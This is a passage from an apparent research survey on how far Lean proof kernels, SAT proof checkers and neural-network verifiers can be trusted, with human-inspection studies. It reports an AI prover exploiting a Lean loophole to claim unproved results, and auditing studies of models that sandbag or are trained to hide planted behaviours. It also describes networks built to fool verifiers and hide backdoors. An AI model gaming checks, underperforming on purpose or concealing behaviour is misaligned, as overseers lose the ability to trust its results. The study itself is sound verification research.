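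The checker treats every line of a real log in much the same way. Practical formats also allow some lines that don't follow from earlier ones, if they can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, and the checker tests for that. Newer formats add hints about which earlier clauses to use, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. It can therefore be simpler, which makes it easier to prove correct.

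Luís Cruz-Filipe, Joao Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp used a format of this kind to check the 200-terabyte proof with a program that they had proved correct in Coq. They also proved two things that no log checker tests: that the formula expresses the colouring problem, and that the shortcuts Heule's team had used to simplify it were valid. If the formula had expressed a different problem, the proof could have passed the check without settling the colouring problem.

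Heule went further in 2017, when he showed that Schur number five is 160. This is the largest n for which the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with five colours without a, b and a + b ever sharing a colour. The proof that no such colouring exists for 1 to 161 is about two petabytes long and would take 1.9 million years to read. A formally verified checker confirmed it.

Machine checking also lets people who don't know or trust each other combine their proofs. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers settled whether each of 4,694 simple algebraic laws implies each of the others, a total of 22,028,942 questions. Earlier online collaborations in mathematics relied on human moderators to review contributions. No moderator could have reviewed millions of them, so the project accepted only proofs that Lean had checked. Of the 8,178,279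 true implications, only 10,657 needed a direct proof because the rest followed from these, but the hardest refutation still took people several months to find and formalize and filled about 4,000 lines. Another volunteer project's final proof, in Coq, rests on an analysis of about 180 million Turing machines (simple abstract computers).

### Eight soundness bugs in one summer

All this depends on the kernel or checker being correct. Lean is the natural test case because an award committee called it the de facto choice for AI systems that do mathematics (cited in Lean, 2026). Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. But between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness bugs and one possible one in the current kernel.

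Two other programs help show how serious the bugs were. Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. It separates the check from the program that produced the proof and allows only axioms on an approved list. Nanoda is an independent kernel, meaning it checks the same proofs by the same logical rules but with separately written code.

| Lean release | Soundness bugs fixed for the first time | Effect on the safeguards |
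|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | 1 | Comparator unaffected |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | 1 | Comparator affected; nanoda free of this bug, but with another of its own |
| 4.33.0 (10 August) | 3, and 1 possible | Comparator affected by 1 of the 3 |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | 3 | Nanoda had 1 of the 3 |

Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixes the same three bugs as version 4.33.1. Two were in the kernel, and the third was in how Lean manages memory.

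AI systems helped find at least five of the eight bugs. The notes for version 4.32.1 credit Patrick Hulin, who had help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, reported the three bugs listed in the notes for version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026). A more thorough search probably explains the sudden run of bugs better than a decline in the code does. If so, the clean record of Lean 3 was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody had searched its kernel in this way.

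None of these notes mentions an accepted theorem that a bug invalidated. Only input built for the purpose could trigger the three bugs in version 4.34.0. According to Lean, they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources but not to a team that compiles its own work. The bug in version 4.32.1 required a malicious program running alongside the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Bugs that take this much effort to trigger are unlikely to have corrupted proofs written in good faith.

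Lean's kernel accepted one false result, a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar produced with AI assistance and published on 25 July. The conjecture is a famous open problem about repeatedly halving a number when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The disproof relied on the kernel bug that version 4.32.2 fixes. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. According to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix within an hour.

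The disproof had also passed nanoda, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out. That kernel didn't have the Lean bug, but Lean (2026) reports in the notes for version 4.32.2 that Kumar had combined the bug with an unrelated one in nanoda. If two kernels would each wrongly accept one invalid proof in a thousand, and their faults are independent, both would accept about one in a million. This calculation works for honest mistakes, but someone who knows of a fault in each kernel can write a proof that uses both.

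Independence can also fail without malice. One of the bugs fixed in August was also present in nanoda, though lean4lean, a third kernel, is believed to have been free of it (Lean, 2026). Two programmers who follow the same rules may make the same mistake, or one may copy it from the other. Kernels can also share components. Lean uses a standard library called GMP for arithmetic on large numbers, and until August its portable releases for Linux used an old version of GMP with bugs that could make Lean's results unsound in rare cases. An independent kernel would catch these errors only if it did its arithmetic another way.

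These problems are not unique to Lean. Machine Logic notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. I would draw a narrower conclusion from these bugs than that kernels can't be trusted.

A kernel's acceptance of a proof is very good evidence when the author was trying to get the proof right, but weaker evidence when the author, human or AI, was trying to get it accepted.

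### Native computation

A kernel evaluates calculations slowly because it applies logical rules one small step at a time. To save time, Lean can compile a calculation into machine code, run it, and add the answer to the proof as an axiom. The kernel doesn't check the calculation, so trusting the proof also means trusting the compiler and everything the compiled code calls.

A function in Lean has two versions, a logical definition that the kernel uses and compiled code that the processor runs. If the two disagree, Lean can prove one answer by logic and the opposite answer by running the code, and anything follows from that contradiction. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports such a mismatch in a function for handling text. The mismatch affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the company used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem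 in a few lines. Anthropic had recently announced a genuine formalization of 13 million lines.

Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and the list for the bogus proof included one that native computation had added. A reader who checked the list would have known that the proof relied on the compiler, but not that the compiled code was wrong.

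Honest authors also use the shortcut, because some calculations are impractical without it. Hellwig (2026), in *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture*, proves a 1996 conjecture about finite fields and formalizes the new part of the proof in Lean. The paper states that readers must still trust Lean's compiler and interpreter for the large computations, as well as two published results that the formal proof takes as axioms. One of these results rests partly on a computer calculation. Rute (2025) discusses AI-written proofs and estimates that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. That seems too harsh for a published theorem with a clear statement, but it is about right for an axiom that an AI system has added to fill a gap.

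The results of the largest SAT proofs also depend on a compiler, because their verified checkers run as compiled programs. Native computation in Lean requires more trust, because it can involve any function in Lean's libraries, while a log checker is a single short program that many people use.

### Correct kernels and failed claims

Many recorded failures occur outside the kernel, for example in the formal statement being proved. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of mathematical problems used to test AI provers in Lean, which contain about 10,000 formal statements including variants. Automated checks produced 4,833 warnings. Many may be false alarms, or repeats caused by overlap between variants, but in 398 cases the tools also produced a machine-checkable demonstration of the defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed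 theorem or a proof that its assumptions contradict each other.

Some of the defects come from Lean's conventions. Lean defines 2/0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0. Subtracting natural numbers in Lean therefore gives the same result as applying a ReLU to the ordinary difference. If the small network's inputs were natural numbers, a specification requiring that x1 − x2 never be negative would hold for every input, whatever its author meant. Other statements left out an assumption or half of the question, and one had contradictory assumptions, like the specification with two swapped numbers.

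A misleading statement can also look normal on the screen. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an example in which Lean accepts the theorem 1 + 0 = 0. The file first redefines "+" as multiplication, which makes the theorem true. Lean's usual commands for inspecting a theorem still display it as 1 + 0 = 0, and its official checking tools, as of May 2025, did not flag it. A person would have to read the definitions above the theorem to discover the change.

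In another case, an error in older versions of Lean allowed one proof command to report success although no proof had gone through the ordinary kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this error, which nobody had told the system to look for. They expect any prover trained by reinforcement learning to exploit whatever loophole raises its reward. This is plausible, and it makes it harder to distinguish honest from dishonest authors, because an AI prover may produce an adversarial proof without anyone intending it.

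In OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026, the word "proved" covers results with different levels of verification. OpenAI had given an unreleased model roughly four thousand problems. Kang and Kim note that by 9 October OpenAI counted 719 manuscripts, down from the 722 reported at the release. OpenAI states that some results lack formal proofs and that some of these could have issues. Its catalogue lists the review status of even the formalized results as unchecked. The catalogue includes a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. People still have to judge whether its formal statement matches the one that mathematicians have been trying to prove.

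The same question was open for OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. About ten thousand agents took 88 hours to produce a proof that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Formalizing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. Later that month, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report, which included comparing the Lean statement with the claim. The exact statement matters because "the Navier–Stokes problem" usually means the version without an outside force, which the result doesn't address.

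Broader evidence supports a result Anthropic announced in August about how many zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a particular line. Mathematicians read and condensed the model's argument, reviewers looked for specific gaps, and Lean checked a formal version. A separate proof by a different method then gave the same bounds. Together, these checks make an undetected mistake in the formal statement unlikely.

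### From theorems to networks

The SAT cases are the closest precedent for network verification. Like a SAT proof, a branch-and-bound certificate records why a huge number of cases fail, and the Schur proof shows that even a very long record of this kind can be checked. But network certificates contain arithmetic on weights and bounds as well as the true and false values found in SAT logs, so a fault in an arithmetic library such as GMP could matter more.

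Like the honest author, most verifiers don't search for weaknesses in the checker. They write certificates by a fixed procedure, so the bugs of 2026 are less of a concern than ordinary programming errors, which a second checker should be good at catching. This changes if an engineering team lets an AI agent write the certificates and rewards it for each one the checker accepts.

A disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts experts who suspect a mistake, and the bug behind it was found in three days. A false UNSAT result about a network would not arouse such suspicion, so engineers would need to run independent checks on every result, whereas mathematicians can limit their investigations to the surprising ones.

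Most theorems also concern exact numbers, while a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results, so 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3. Before version 4.33.0, Lean's built-in floating-point numbers were opaque, and users could prove almost nothing about them. Lean (2026) describes a new logical model of these numbers, which its developers compared with the behaviour of real processors on a standard set of test cases. A proof about a network's rounded arithmetic could now use that model, but it would still depend on those tests for evidence that the model matches the hardware.

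## Studies of how well people inspect proofs, code and networks

The history of mathematics shows that careful readers sometimes miss errors, but not how often, because nobody knows how many errors remain undiscovered. Experiments can give a better estimate because researchers choose what people inspect and, in some experiments, plant the fault, so they know what the inspectors should have found.

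### Readers of short proofs

Many writers on mathematics assume that experts agree on whether a proof is valid. In 2003 Annie Selden and John Selden wrote of "remarkably uniform agreement" among mathematicians, although they had tested only students. They asked eight undergraduates to judge four attempted proofs that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. According to Weber (2008), the students' first verdicts were no better than chance, but their later ones improved when the interviewer's questions made them think again.

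Weber gave the same four arguments to eight research mathematicians. Inglis and Alcock (2012) report in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* that all eight agreed about two of the arguments. One mathematician disagreed with the rest about a third argument, and two disagreed with the rest about the fourth, so 3 of the 32 verdicts (about 9%) went against the majority. That is a high rate for simple arguments about whole numbers, but eight people are too few to estimate it reliably.

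Inglis and Alcock then recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and first-year students as they judged short proofs. The mathematicians again seemed to disagree about some of the proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on formulas and other surface features, while the mathematicians more often looked back and forth between consecutive lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were working out why each line followed from the one before.

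Readers have to do this because ordinary proofs leave steps out. Someone might prove that the small network's output never exceeds 1 by writing only that its two neurons are never active together. The reader has to notice that a step is missing, work it out (the active neuron's value is the difference of two numbers between 0 and 1), and judge whether it is right. One reader may accept the gap while another rejects the proof for it. Weber also saw mathematicians fill such gaps by trying a few examples, which can make a step plausible but doesn't prove it.

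A larger study suggests that differing standards explain part of the disagreement. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus, and they disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Lapses of attention alone would not obviously explain the difference between the pure and applied mathematicians.

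Results are more encouraging for conventional proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians and found strong consensus on whether the typical ones were proofs. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and they knew that colleagues might not share their view of those two.

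Mathematicians' judgments of a proof can also depend on who they think wrote it. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews with nine mathematicians about six arguments, varying whether each argument was said to come from a mathematician or a student. Verdicts on identical arguments changed with the attribution. This is partly reasonable, since a mathematician who skips a step can probably justify it and a student may not be able to. Someone reading certificates would be wrong to make the same allowance for a respected verifier, which can also have bugs, whereas a checker applies the same rules to every file.

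These results make it hard to treat one expert's approval as a fixed standard for judging a checker. They don't give an error rate for people reading certificates, though. A certificate leaves no gaps for readers to argue about, but it is hard to read because it is long, and none of these experiments tested the effect of length.

### Reviewers of code

In a code review, developers read a program to find mistakes before anyone relies on it. Security reviews are the most useful comparison because a security vulnerability, like a soundness bug, can go unnoticed for years in a program that seems to work. Suppose a checker tests the arithmetic in each case of the small network's certificate but never tests whether the cases cover all inputs. It will accept every valid certificate, so everyday use won't expose the bug, but it will also accept a certificate that leaves out the case x1 ≤ x2.

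In a controlled test, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) asked developers to find vulnerabilities planted in a web application (*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*). Their results and later studies of real projects suggest that reviewers recognize certain familiar problems, such as cross-site scripting, but find relatively few of the vulnerabilities overall. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser.

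Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) examined 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the programming language PHP. Reviewers had raised concerns about 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness. This doesn't measure how often reviewers catch weaknesses, because a category counts even if they noticed it once and missed it many times, and weaknesses that nobody noticed leave no comments.

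Reviewers do better when they know what to look for. In experiments, many developers who had missed a vulnerability found it after being warned about it, though others still missed it, especially when the code did not suggest an obvious attack. Checklists have also helped. A reviewer of a proof checker could ask whether it tests that the cases cover every input, rounds bounds in the safe direction, and rejects a damaged file. A list like this is practical for a few hundred lines of code, but one for a whole verifier would be much longer and probably incomplete.

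The evidence comes from code that people wrote, so it may not apply to checkers written by AI agents, such as those in Philipp's project. The agents' mistakes may differ from the ones reviewers have learned to expect.

### Predicting what a network will do

Reading a network's weights is harder to score than reading a proof, because there is no agreed list of things to find. Researchers usually test prediction instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes simulatability as how well someone who has an explanation of a model can predict its outputs. This is a sensible test, because anyone who knows that the small network computes the distance between its inputs can predict an output of 0.3 for (0.5, 0.2) without working through the arithmetic layer by layer.

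The largest experiment of this kind tested single units, small parts of a network that respond to some feature of an image. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, recruited more than 1,900 crowd workers and collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine vision models. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new images activated it more.

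In the easiest version, the two new images came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. With real photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it about 60% of the time. The newest models were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder for two of the models by taking the new images from the unit's 99th percentile of activation, which is still far from its ordinary behaviour. Accuracy fell sharply, and it dropped nearly to chance when the examples were synthetic images. People had learned what activates a unit most, but that told them little about how it responds to other inputs. This matters for verification because a property covers ordinary inputs too.

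Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Even then, the results would describe each unit separately, not how the units combine to produce an answer.

These were image models from 2023 and earlier. Language models offer another kind of explanation because they can describe their own reasoning. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such descriptions help people predict a model's answers. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a modified version of the question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. The volunteers made predictions both with and without GPT-4's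 explanation of its first answer.

The explanations raised the accuracy of participants' predictions from 61.4% to 63.4%. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On questions that reversed an assumption, accuracy was only 40% even with explanations, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing detail that was irrelevant to GPT-4's next answer.

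Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help people understand a model, but this seems generous given the small gain in accuracy and the limited sample. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people who feel they understand a network may see less need for a proof.

Researchers have begun to replace human participants with language models, which are cheaper. In Hong and Roth's study, however, the language-model judge matched people's yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* adds that a model can succeed without using the explanation, in which case its success is little evidence of whether the explanation would help a person.

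### Faults that nobody has described

An engineer inspecting a network usually wants to know whether something is wrong with it, and may have no particular fault in mind. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that has no meaningful connection with the task. For example, if most bone scans of one kind carry a certain hospital's tag, a network may learn to classify them by the tag instead of the bone.

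Adebayo and colleagues trained some networks to depend on a spurious signal. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants knew that the classifier might rely on such a signal and others did not.

Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the classifier's predictions. SmoothGrad highlights the pixels that most affect an answer. TCAV measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept the user chose, such as stripes. Influence functions identify the training images that most affected an answer. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

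| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who used TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model, and only after a warning. SmoothGrad and TCAV did help somewhat even without a warning, lowering the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team with a deadline might well deploy a model that its reviewers felt unsure about.

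Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms in separate tests without participants. Methods that highlight pixels often marked a hospital tag even when the network didn't rely on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown spurious correlations. Even if they are, a person still has to notice the clue and understand what it means.

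A verifier would not have found the hospital tag on its own either. A network that relies on the tag can be locally robust around every scan, because small changes to the pixels don't remove the tag. Once somebody suspects the tag, they can write a property requiring that adding it never changes the answer. A verifier could then check this property for a given scan and every possible brightness of the tag. A person has to supply the suspicion, which usually comes from knowing how hospitals produce their scans and is unlikely to come from inspecting the weights.

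### Searches for planted behaviour

Auditing exercises give inspectors more time and better tools. One team plants an unwanted behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), three or four people had to work out which of five language models were deliberately underperforming in tests. They classified one correctly after 160 person-hours and two after 80 more.

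Guessing would have got two or three right on average. The team's early mistakes included accusing all three harmless models. It had done better in an easier practice round, where simple methods mostly worked, although it missed one underperforming model there too. In the last 80 hours the team could also train the models, and doing so exposed an underperforming model it had previously cleared. So inspection can succeed, but the opposing team had designed these models to mislead the inspectors. The exercise also had only one team of inspectors, so it can't give a general success rate.

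Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*, using an AI investigator instead of people. They built 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and trained the models not to admit it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could name ten suspicions per model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs by conversation alone and in 58.0% with a tool that generated many varied prompts.

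Some behaviours were easy to find. The investigator identified one concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs by conversation alone. Tools that examine a model's internal workings were less helpful. They improved results on some models but made little difference on others, and one reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could bring up relevant evidence that the investigator then didn't use well. Adebayo's participants may have had the same difficulty.

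Both exercises used language models with billions of weights, and people might do better with a small network that controls one machine. Inspection is also limited in principle, because under standard cryptographic assumptions someone who trains a network can plant behaviour in it that no efficient inspection will find.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) compared a proof about a network with people's judgement. The network classified small images of handwritten digits, and its developers had proved that it gave the correct answer for at least 87% of the test images even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted the original image's label as correct, which assumes that no change of that size can turn one digit into another.

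Tramèr and colleagues tested the assumption. They wrote a program that altered 100 test images within the permitted distance, trying to make each look like a different digit. One researcher also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then classified a mix of altered and original images. All forty gave the same answer for 98 of 100 original images.

On the images altered by the program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof. But it agreed with people's labels only 63% of the time, because many images now showed a different digit. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues found nothing wrong with the mathematics of the proof, but the network should have changed its answer for many of these images.

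The same mistake can occur with the small network. It classifies (0.9, 0.1) as "far apart", but its answer changes within a distance of 0.2 from that point. Suppose an engineer wants a more impressive result and trains a new network to answer "far apart" for every input within 0.4 of the point. A verifier returns UNSAT and a proved checker accepts the certificate. But those inputs include (0.5, 0.5), where the two numbers are equal, and anyone who looked at it would see that the right answer is "close".

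Pursuing the wrong property can also make a network worse. Tramèr and colleagues compared an ordinary network with five built to resist small changes to an image. They tested the networks on images altered, at a distance of 0.4 from the originals, so that people read them as a different digit. The ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, and the five robust networks agreed between 8% and 27% of the time, though some of the five had not been designed for changes this large.

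A better measure of distance would reduce the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues show why a simple formula is unlikely to remove it. An ideal measure would put every image of a 3 closer to a given 3 than any image of another digit. A program could then classify any new image by finding the nearest labelled example. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as the network's original task of classifying every image correctly.

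The forty evaluators looked at inputs covered by the theorem and gave their own answers, which were enough to show that the theorem didn't mean what it appeared to mean. An engineer could do the same before running a verifier by generating inputs near the edge of the permitted set and asking a few people to label them. None of the evaluators saw the proof, the verifier's code or the weights, so the experiment didn't test whether people can recognize a false UNSAT.

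Relying on human judgment works well for handwritten digits because a digit is a 5 if people read it as a 5. It would work less well for ACAS Xu. Few people could tell from its five input numbers which advisory is right, and even an experienced pilot's opinion would need checking against simulated flights.

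## Experiments in which verifiers proved false statements

A verifier can declare a property proved when it is false. This differs from the robustness proof for handwritten digits, which was correct but concerned the wrong property. Researchers have provoked false proofs by choosing unusual inputs, building unusual networks, and planting counterexamples. Some of these failures came from rounding and others from ordinary programming mistakes.

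### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as if it computed with real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic. Double precision, a common format, keeps about 16 decimal digits. The number 10^16 + 1 needs 17, so the computer rounds it to 10^16 and calculates (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 as 0. If it subtracts first, as in (10^16 − 10^16) + 1, it gets the correct answer, 1.

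An ONNX file doesn't necessarily fix the order in which a neuron adds up its terms, so one file can give different outputs on different machines. *TAO* (2025) lists the scheduling of parallel work among the causes of these differences, so repeated runs on one machine may also differ.

Trained networks rarely contain numbers as large as 10^16, but the small network, which answers "far apart" when y exceeds 0.5, can give a wrong answer with ordinary ones. If x1 is at least 0.75 and x2 is at most 0.25 − 2^−26, or about 0.249999985, then over the real numbers y is at least 0.5 + 2^−26 and the network always answers "far apart". But single precision, the usual format for networks, has no number between 0.5 and 0.5 + 2^−24. For the inputs 0.75 and 0.25 − 2^−26, the computer rounds y down to exactly 0.5 and the network answers "close", which violates the property even though the proof over the real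 numbers is correct.

Verifiers usually use floating-point arithmetic too, so their own rounding errors can make them report UNSAT for a property that is false even over the real numbers. More careful arithmetic inside the verifier prevents this mistake but doesn't help with the example above, where the verifier's bound is already correct.

### Borderline inputs

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for false proofs about networks not designed to mislead a verifier. They trained two small image classifiers, one on handwritten digits and one on small colour photographs, to resist small changes to an image. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns each query into an optimization problem and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver.

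Changing a single pixel by up to a millionth made the output fluctuate irregularly. No ReLU switched between active and inactive, so rounding caused the fluctuations. Fluctuations of this size matter only when a property barely holds, so Jia and Rinard looked for such cases. For each classifier, they took 32 images around which MIPVerify had proved local robustness. They darkened each image until MIPVerify only just declared the network robust, then searched within the permitted distance for an image on which rounding changed the answer. PyTorch, a machine learning library, offers several ways to compute the same layers, and they tried five, for a total of 320 cases.

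They found a counterexample in 82 cases, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs. The Winograd method, which is fast but rounds less accurately, failed in 32 of its 64 cases. The least affected method failed in 8 of 64. In 18 cases the borderline image supplied by MIPVerify was already a counterexample when they ran the network, so they didn't need the final search.

Jia and Rinard chose images for which the proof had almost no margin, so the overall rate of about one in four is not an error rate for ordinary queries. In the hardest case where they succeeded, the correct class was ahead by only 0.00032 before the final search. If the correct class had stayed ahead by 0.1 throughout the permitted region, the network would probably have been safe from this attack.

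Imprecision gave CROWN, an incomplete verifier, some protection against proving false statements. It proved robustness around 29 of the 32 original digit images but around none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to confirm a property that barely held. Jia and Rinard got it to prove a false statement only by constructing a network for the purpose. To save time, verifiers often merge a layer whose ReLUs are always active with the next layer. The merged weights are equivalent over the real numbers but produce different rounding errors, and in the constructed network this difference changed the answer with all five methods.

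### Networks built to mislead

Rounding errors can also be large. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built a network containing a sum much like the one with 10^16. For some inputs the sum should equal 1, but a solver that adds the terms in an unfavourable order gets 0. The rest of the network depends on this sum, so the error changes the classification of a whole region of inputs.

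In one experiment, MIPVerify checked 8,500 variants of a network for valid inputs that could change the network's answer. Every variant had such an input, but MIPVerify reported that none did, with each of three different solvers. Requiring a margin would not have prevented this, because the error is as large as the network's output.

A person reading the weights would have had an advantage with the simplest version, which contains enormous weights that Zombori and colleagues admit are easy to spot. But they also made a version that spread these weights over 20 or 50 layers, so that none stood out. In every group of these disguised networks, MIPVerify gave wrong results for at least 92% with all three solvers. They report that the same technique can hide a backdoor, a secret trigger for unwanted behaviour, in an otherwise normal network. Tiny changes to the weights defeat this attack, though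 Zombori and colleagues expect others are possible.

Verifiers that round their bounds carefully avoid this flaw because they don't depend on a solver's unreliable arithmetic. Later researchers therefore exploited the difference between a network's mathematical definition and its behavior when deployed. They designed a two-class classifier that behaves normally in some computing environments and swaps its two answers in another. As far as they knew, the approach would mislead every sound verifier.

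Even a careful verifier can be correct about the real-number network and still give a useless guarantee, as the sum 10^16 − 10^16 + 1 shows. A verifier that computes it from left to right gets exactly 1, with no rounding to signal a problem. A machine that adds the 1 to 10^16 before subtracting gets 0 because of rounding. Zombori and colleagues point out that the person who submits a network for verification may also control how it runs. If a certification body approves only the network file, that person can still choose the order of operations.

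### Planted counterexamples

These researchers could expose wrong UNSAT results only because they had counterexamples. Often no counterexample is known, which also makes results in the annual verification competition hard to judge. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to contain counterexamples chosen beforehand.

The data were random: either lists of ten numbers or images of 5 by 5 pixels, each with one of two arbitrary labels. For half of these inputs, the researchers picked a point near the maximum permitted distance from the input as the counterexample. They then trained the network to give the wrong answer at that point and the right answer at every other point an attack program might try. The counterexample had to be hidden from these programs because many verifiers run one first and, if it finds a counterexample, return SAT without running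 the code that constructs proofs.

Giving a network a counterexample conflicts with hiding it from attacks, and standard training failed to do both. Zhou and colleagues therefore stopped rewarding the wrong answer once its score was slightly higher than the correct answer's, since a large lead made the counterexample easier to find. They also trained each network on attacks from up to 300 recent rounds as well as the latest one, so that it wouldn't become vulnerable to old attacks while learning to resist new ones. When they used only the latest attacks, they got no hidden counterexamples.

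After training, they attacked the networks much more intensively and discarded every planted counterexample the attacks found. The finished benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. It also includes 260 queries with no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

Four verifiers had 100 seconds for each query. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each marked up to 10 false properties as proved, all for networks with average-pooling layers. The 2023 version of Marabou marked 29 false properties as proved, for vision transformers (a type of image model) and for a network with the smooth activation function tanh. Marabou's 2024 version and a verifier called PyRAT made no such mistakes, but neither supported the vision transformers.

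An average-pooling layer slides a window over an image and outputs the average at each position. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT compute bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, which treated the window as if it always moved by its own width. When a network moved the window by a different amount, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed this after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Before then, an engineer who checked one verifier's result with the other could have seen both prove the same false statement.

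Marabou's developers suspect a fault in how the verifier works with Gurobi but haven't established the cause. Zhou and colleagues attribute none of the false proofs to rounding.

Producing no false proofs on this benchmark is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues modified α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to discard a random share of the new cases at every split, then ran them on four of the networks. The modified verifiers produced no false proofs until they discarded at least 38% of the new cases. Presumably they usually ran out of time before completing any proof. The benchmark could therefore easily miss a bug that discards one case in a thousand.

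### Why bugs and rounding need different remedies

The pooling bug came from one wrong assumption, and the developers could correct it once they had a failing example. Known-answer tests, a second verifier with separate code, and certificates can all reveal bugs of this kind. Rounding is harder to deal with because floating-point arithmetic is working as designed. A certificate checker that uses exact arithmetic would catch a verifier's rounding mistakes, but it would rightly accept the real-number proof about the small network that fails in single precision. Even a formally verified certifier has this limitation if its correctness theorem treats the network's arithmetic as exact.

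Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying a slightly larger distance than necessary, such as 0.1, and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, because the error could exceed that margin. Zombori's experiment shows that their objection is decisive when someone may have built the network to mislead. For an honestly trained network, a generous margin still makes an accidental false proof less likely.

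With conservative rounding, a verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up when a result falls between two floating-point numbers. For (10^16 + 1) − 10^16, this gives an interval from 0 to 2, which contains both the correct answer and the answer the machine would compute. To cover the deployed network, the verifier must also allow for rounding when the network runs. In the single-precision example, the property holds by only 2^−26, but the subtraction could be off by as much as 2^−25, so a verifier that allowed for this error would return "unknown" instead of UNSAT.

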